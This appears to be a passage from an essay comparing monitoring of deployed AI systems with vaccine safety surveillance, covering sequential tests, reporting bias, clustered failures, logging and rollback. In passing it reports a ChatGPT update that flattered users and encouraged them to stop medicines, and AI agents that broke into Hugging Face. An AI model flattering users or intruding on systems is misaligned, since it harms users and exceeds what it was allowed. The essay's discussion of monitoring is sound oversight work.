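| Who is most likely to report | Reports needed to detect 1.2-fold excess | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports needed to detect 1.8-fold excess | True relative risk of flagged group |
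|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The figures are averages over 100 random orderings of the reports, and in one ordering the slowest test had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. The flagged groups had higher rates of the harm on average, even when most reports came from people whom the lender might reasonably have refused. Slightly raising the excess that the test was set to detect made it far slower, so an overseer who allows for large differences in reporting may wait a long time for an alarm.

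A faster but less strict version of the test can flag groups whose risk is barely elevated. In a simulation where applicants with poor finances were the most likely to report, it detected a 1.6-fold excess after an average of 271 reports, but the flagged groups had a true relative risk of only 1.05. Some groups filed up to 2.7 times as many reports per harmful event as the average, so differences in reporting alone could produce a 1.6-fold excess.

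The measure of harm counts refusals of financially healthy applicants as a share of everyone in the group, so a group can have a high relative risk partly because more of its members have healthy finances. An overseer would need to account for that effect before accusing a lender of discrimination.

Hospitals already collect reports of this kind about AI scribes, which write notes from recordings of medical appointments. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), 18.5% of clinicians' safety-related comments on one product were about the names, doses or instructions for medicines. The hospital can use this figure to decide what to check first, but it doesn't measure how often the scribe makes errors.

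### Where the comparison with vaccines breaks down

Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems with pathogens because both reach populations of unknown size and records of the resulting harm are incomplete. Epidemiologists have long drawn conclusions from such data, so methods for classifying phases and trends borrow from epidemiology. Monitoring vaccines is easier than tracking a pathogen because of conditions that most AI monitoring lacks.

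| | Vaccines | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Often stable for years | May change every few weeks |
| Exposure | Doses, which the VSD records | Known to the company but seldom to outsiders |
| Case definition | Usually a medical diagnosis | Often disputed |
| Background rate | Available from earlier or unvaccinated patients | Often unknown |
| Relation between cases | Mostly independent | Many copies can fail at once |
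| Deliberate misuse | Plays little part | Attackers hide and adapt |
| Records | Health-care organisations hold them | The developer usually holds them |

MaxSPRT works best when a product's risk has stayed the same since its release, but updates can change an AI system's risk. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant causes harm at the expected rate for ten months, and then an update doubles that rate. The ten good months dilute the new evidence, so the test needs a little over three months to raise an alarm instead of four weeks. The chain could start a new test with each update, but with monthly updates, each test would cover only 10 expected events and have a 73% chance of detecting a doubling. If each of the 12 tests in a year had a 5% false-alarm limit, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 46%.

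Other companies can change the product too. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who adapt a general-purpose model can unintentionally weaken its safety features. Two reports about the same model may therefore concern systems that behave differently. Epidemiologists face a slower version of this problem, since pathogens mutate and flu vaccines change from season to season.

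A company that runs a chatbot can count conversations more precisely than CDC can count most vaccine doses. Outsiders usually know less about how much a chatbot is used than VAERS analysts know about how many doses were given, since the analysts can at least look up national vaccination surveys.

Neither vaccine safety surveillance nor AI monitoring has complete or final records. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that sequential tests of medical products generally assume that data from earlier checks will not change, although health records can. AI incident records change even more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that self-driving incidents entered the database an average of 170 days after they happened. A sequential test on that database would repeatedly use counts that later reports change.

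**Case definitions.** The VSD can count seizures because doctors diagnose them and health plans record the diagnoses. Doctors can make mistakes, and VAERS contains many unconfirmed diagnoses, but people broadly agree on what a seizure is. People agree less on what counts as a harmful chatbot reply, even among the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. AI overseers could reduce this disagreement by adopting written case definitions, as epidemiologists do, and keeping them fixed while measuring a trend.

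**Background rates.** Some people have seizures, heart problems or strokes soon after a vaccination by coincidence, so researchers need to know how many of these events to expect. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests that compared the rate of each condition after vaccination with its usual rate. A wrong expected rate can make such a test unreliable. If events normally occur 50% more often than researchers assume, a MaxSPRT that runs until the assumed rate predicts 50 events will raise a false alarm about 83% of the time. More data make this worse, because the test becomes more likely to detect the gap between the true and assumed rates.

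An overseer of chatbots has no good expected rate for suicide among users who discuss it, since these users are at higher risk than the general population. The MMRV comparison suggests a way around this. A company could randomly assign users to the old or new version of its model and compare the two groups, without needing to know how often harm occurs without a chatbot. For some AI harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the background rate is practically zero, so one case can be enough to show that an AI system caused the harm.

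Children's reactions to a vaccine are independent of one another, apart from rare problems such as a contaminated batch. Copies of an AI model can fail together because they share the same weaknesses, and an update can introduce a fault into all of them on the same day. Agents that communicate can also spread a behaviour to one another, as they did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

A test that assumes independent cases can fail badly when cases are clustered. Suppose an overseer expects 2 harmful events in a period, but harm always occurs in groups of ten. That is an average of 0.2 groups per period, which gives an 18% chance of at least one group. Ten events against 2 expected give a log-likelihood ratio of 8.1, far above any boundary in the earlier table. The false-alarm rate would therefore be at least 18% instead of 5%, even though the underlying rate had not changed. Epidemiologists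 who study contagious diseases often deal with clustered cases, so their outbreak models may suit AI agents better than vaccine tests do.

**Deliberate misuse.** Vaccine monitoring assumes that people are not trying to use the vaccine as a weapon. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which assumes that risk comes from recorded use. Attackers don't announce what they are doing, and most failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify the cyberattacks among their trial cases. They could classify voice-clone fraud, in which a scammer imitates someone's voice, only by using a broad population as the exposure instead of the people scammers had targeted. If scammers made twice as many calls with the same success rate, this method would show the harm per exposure doubling.

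Pathogens also evolve to escape vaccines and drugs, but through mutation and selection, whereas a scammer can read about a new safeguard and change tactics the same day. An overseer who sees fewer cases after introducing a safeguard therefore has to check whether attackers have stopped or have moved to a method the monitor does not detect.

### Logs, replay and rapid withdrawal

AI developers can also keep more detailed records than epidemiologists have. A company can log every conversation or agent run, with the exact model version and the time. The Vaccine Safety Datalink records a vaccination and later diagnoses, but not what happened in the body between them. When a vaccination and a reaction are recorded on the same day, the electronic files may not show which came first.

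Logs also let a developer replay a conversation with a new model and compare its reply with the original, as Anthropic did with real conversations that an older model had answered. Vaccine researchers cannot do the same, because they cannot observe how the same child would have responded to a different vaccine under the same conditions. Re-runs can turn out differently, though, and a user who received a different reply might have written something different next. Developers can use replay to measure whether a reply improves, but not whether the user would have been better off.

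A team can also test a monitor by replaying old records. Before introducing weekly surveillance, VSD researchers replayed the RotaShield data as if it had arrived week by week, and the system detected the link with intussusception relatively easily. AI companies could likewise run their monitors on logs from before a known failure and publish the detection delay.

Withdrawal is faster too, at least for models that run on the developer's own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and had encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025). RotaShield, by contrast, remained in use for months. But a faulty ChatGPT update could reach far more people in a week than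 RotaShield did in its time on the market, because ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025.

That quick response depended on the fault being easy to notice and share. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast it with reports on Reddit of people who developed delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those reports drew magazine coverage but no comparable public action from OpenAI. The cause was probably harder to fix, but there was also no system to collect the reports and test whether they formed a pattern.

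Someone needs to analyse complaints together as well as collect them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must answer each one. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that has come from patterns in its database, although academic researchers have found worrying trends in it. VAERS staff look for conditions that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Laws that require a separate investigation of each serious AI incident could share the complaint database's weakness unless someone also analyses the reports together.

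Choosing who runs the reporting system involves the same trade-off between access and independence as choosing who investigates an incident. An outside body can apply public pressure but usually sees only the reports it receives. A business customer, such as a hospital that uses an AI scribe, is between an outside body and the developer. It can check the scribe's notes against its own records and change how its staff use the product, but it can't alter the model.

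The VSD offers a way to analyse private patient records while keeping them behind each organisation's firewall. A coordinating centre sends the same program to every site, and each site returns only the data needed for the analysis. For weekly monitoring, sites return 5 to 10 variables, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number with each condition, by age and sex. Davis warns that researchers always want to add more variables, which makes the weekly data slower and more expensive to produce.

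A regulator could ask AI companies for weekly counts similar to those in the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), such as conversations, flagged replies and confirmed harms for each model version, without reading ordinary users' conversations. The companies would have to use the same definitions, and an independent reviewer would have to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. The health-care organisations in the VSD do not make the vaccines they monitor, whereas an AI company would supply evidence about its own product.
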